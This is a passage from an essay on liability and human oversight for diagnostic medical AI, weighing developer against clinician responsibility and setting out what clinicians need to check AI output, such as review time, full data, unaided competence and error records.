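There are good reasons not to move all the responsibility to developers. The endocrinologist has examined the patient and the developer hasn't. The doctor can also accept the flag, override it, repeat the ultrasound in a few months, or ask a colleague to look at the images. Someone has to make that choice for this patient, and a doctor who doesn't have to answer for it has less reason to make it carefully. Dratsch and colleagues' untested proposal to make radiologists feel accountable rests on the same idea.

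Full liability for developers could also make the software worse. A company that had to pay for every missed cancer but not for needless biopsies would have a strong incentive to flag almost everything. Doctors would face many more false alarms, and some would start to ignore them.

Doctors already answer for how they use other imperfect tests, such as blood tests. They have a duty to know roughly how often the test is wrong, consider whether the result fits the patient, and repeat the test if it doesn't. Nobody expects them to spot a laboratory's mistake by looking at the blood sample. A similar duty seems fair for AI. It is much less demanding than a duty to catch every error, but doctors can fulfil it only if the AI's maker publishes error rates for patients like theirs.

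A duty to catch every error is hardest to defend if the AI is more accurate than the doctor. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) cites studies in which AI alone did better at complex medical reasoning than people using it, but notes that such studies don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. A doctor using a more accurate AI could be blamed for overruling it when it is right, but also for following it in the few cases where it is wrong.

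### Who could have prevented the error

A reasonable principle is that responsibility should fall on whoever could have prevented the error. The table applies this principle to errors from the earlier cases by showing who was best placed to prevent each one. That party would not necessarily be liable in court.

| Error | Could a clinician have caught it? | Best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
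| ECG software reports fibrillation although P waves are visible | Yes, with enough skill | The doctor, and whoever trained the doctor |
| Software leaves an episode out of a two-week heart report | No, the physician never sees it | The maker or the monitoring service |
| A seizure alert is false and nobody present can read the EEG | Only by looking at the patient | The maker, and a hospital that could provide a remote neurologist |
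| A radiologist dismisses a tumour that the AI marked | Yes | The radiologist |
| AI clears a mammogram that no radiologist reads | No | The maker and the screening programme |

In assistive use, a maker can argue that the doctor should have noticed the mistake. That argument isn't available in autonomous use, so the maker and the screening programme have to agree in advance who will compensate a patient. If the maker accepts liability, it has a financial reason to look for and reduce missed diagnoses.

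The maker of a diagnostic AI might be able to afford liability for the cancers it misses. At PRAIM's rates, an AI that cleared the least suspicious mammograms would miss about ten cancers that radiologists would have found for every 100,000 women screened. If the maker paid €200,000 for each (an invented sum), the total would be €2 million, or €20 per woman screened. A maker that refused this liability would leave the cost to the programme or the patients. The refusal might also suggest that the maker was less confident in its error rate than its marketing implied.

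### What the person checking would need

A duty to check AI output does little if the clinician has no time to do it. AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI to lighten clinicians' work, but that clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to gain that benefit. A hospital that cuts reading time from 60 seconds to 30 because of AI can't assume that clinicians still check as thoroughly. It should set a minimum time for reviewing difficult cases and include that time in the cost of the software.

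The overseer also needs access to the underlying data. For a long heart recording, that means the whole recording, not just the strips the software selected. Such a recording can contain a million heartbeats, so access is of little use unless someone has time to look at a sample of the unselected parts. If nobody has time, the hospital shouldn't record the result as verified by a physician.

Competence has to include the ability to read the test without AI. A hospital could assess this with recorded cases, as it could for endoscopists, and include some that the AI gets wrong. A certificate from a course on AI would not show that a doctor can recognise fibrillation or a seizure.

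Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to override the system, but doing so can be difficult in practice. If overriding a flag requires a written justification and accepting it takes one click, a tired doctor will accept more flags. Hospitals could ask for the same short explanation for either choice. They could also offer a quick second opinion when a doctor disagrees with the AI's finding on something serious, and promise not to discipline a doctor for a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong.

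Finally, someone has to record how often clinicians correct the AI's errors. The record should contain the AI's original result, the clinician's decision and what the patient turned out to have, with misses and false alarms counted separately. Where possible, it should also include the opinion the clinician formed before seeing the AI's result. Otherwise, when a clinician accepts that result, it is unclear whether they agreed with it or failed to check it carefully.

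Few hospitals could collect enough of this evidence alone. Suppose an AI misses a visible cancer in one of every 2,000 women screened (an invented rate). A site that screens 24,000 women a year would have 12 such cases annually. It would need about 100 cases, or more than eight years of screening, to estimate the share that radiologists catch to within ten percentage points. Twelve sites of that size could pool enough cases in about eight months, plus the time it takes for interval cancers to appear. Regulators could require makers to collect these records as a condition of sale, since the maker is usually the only party that deals with every hospital using the software.
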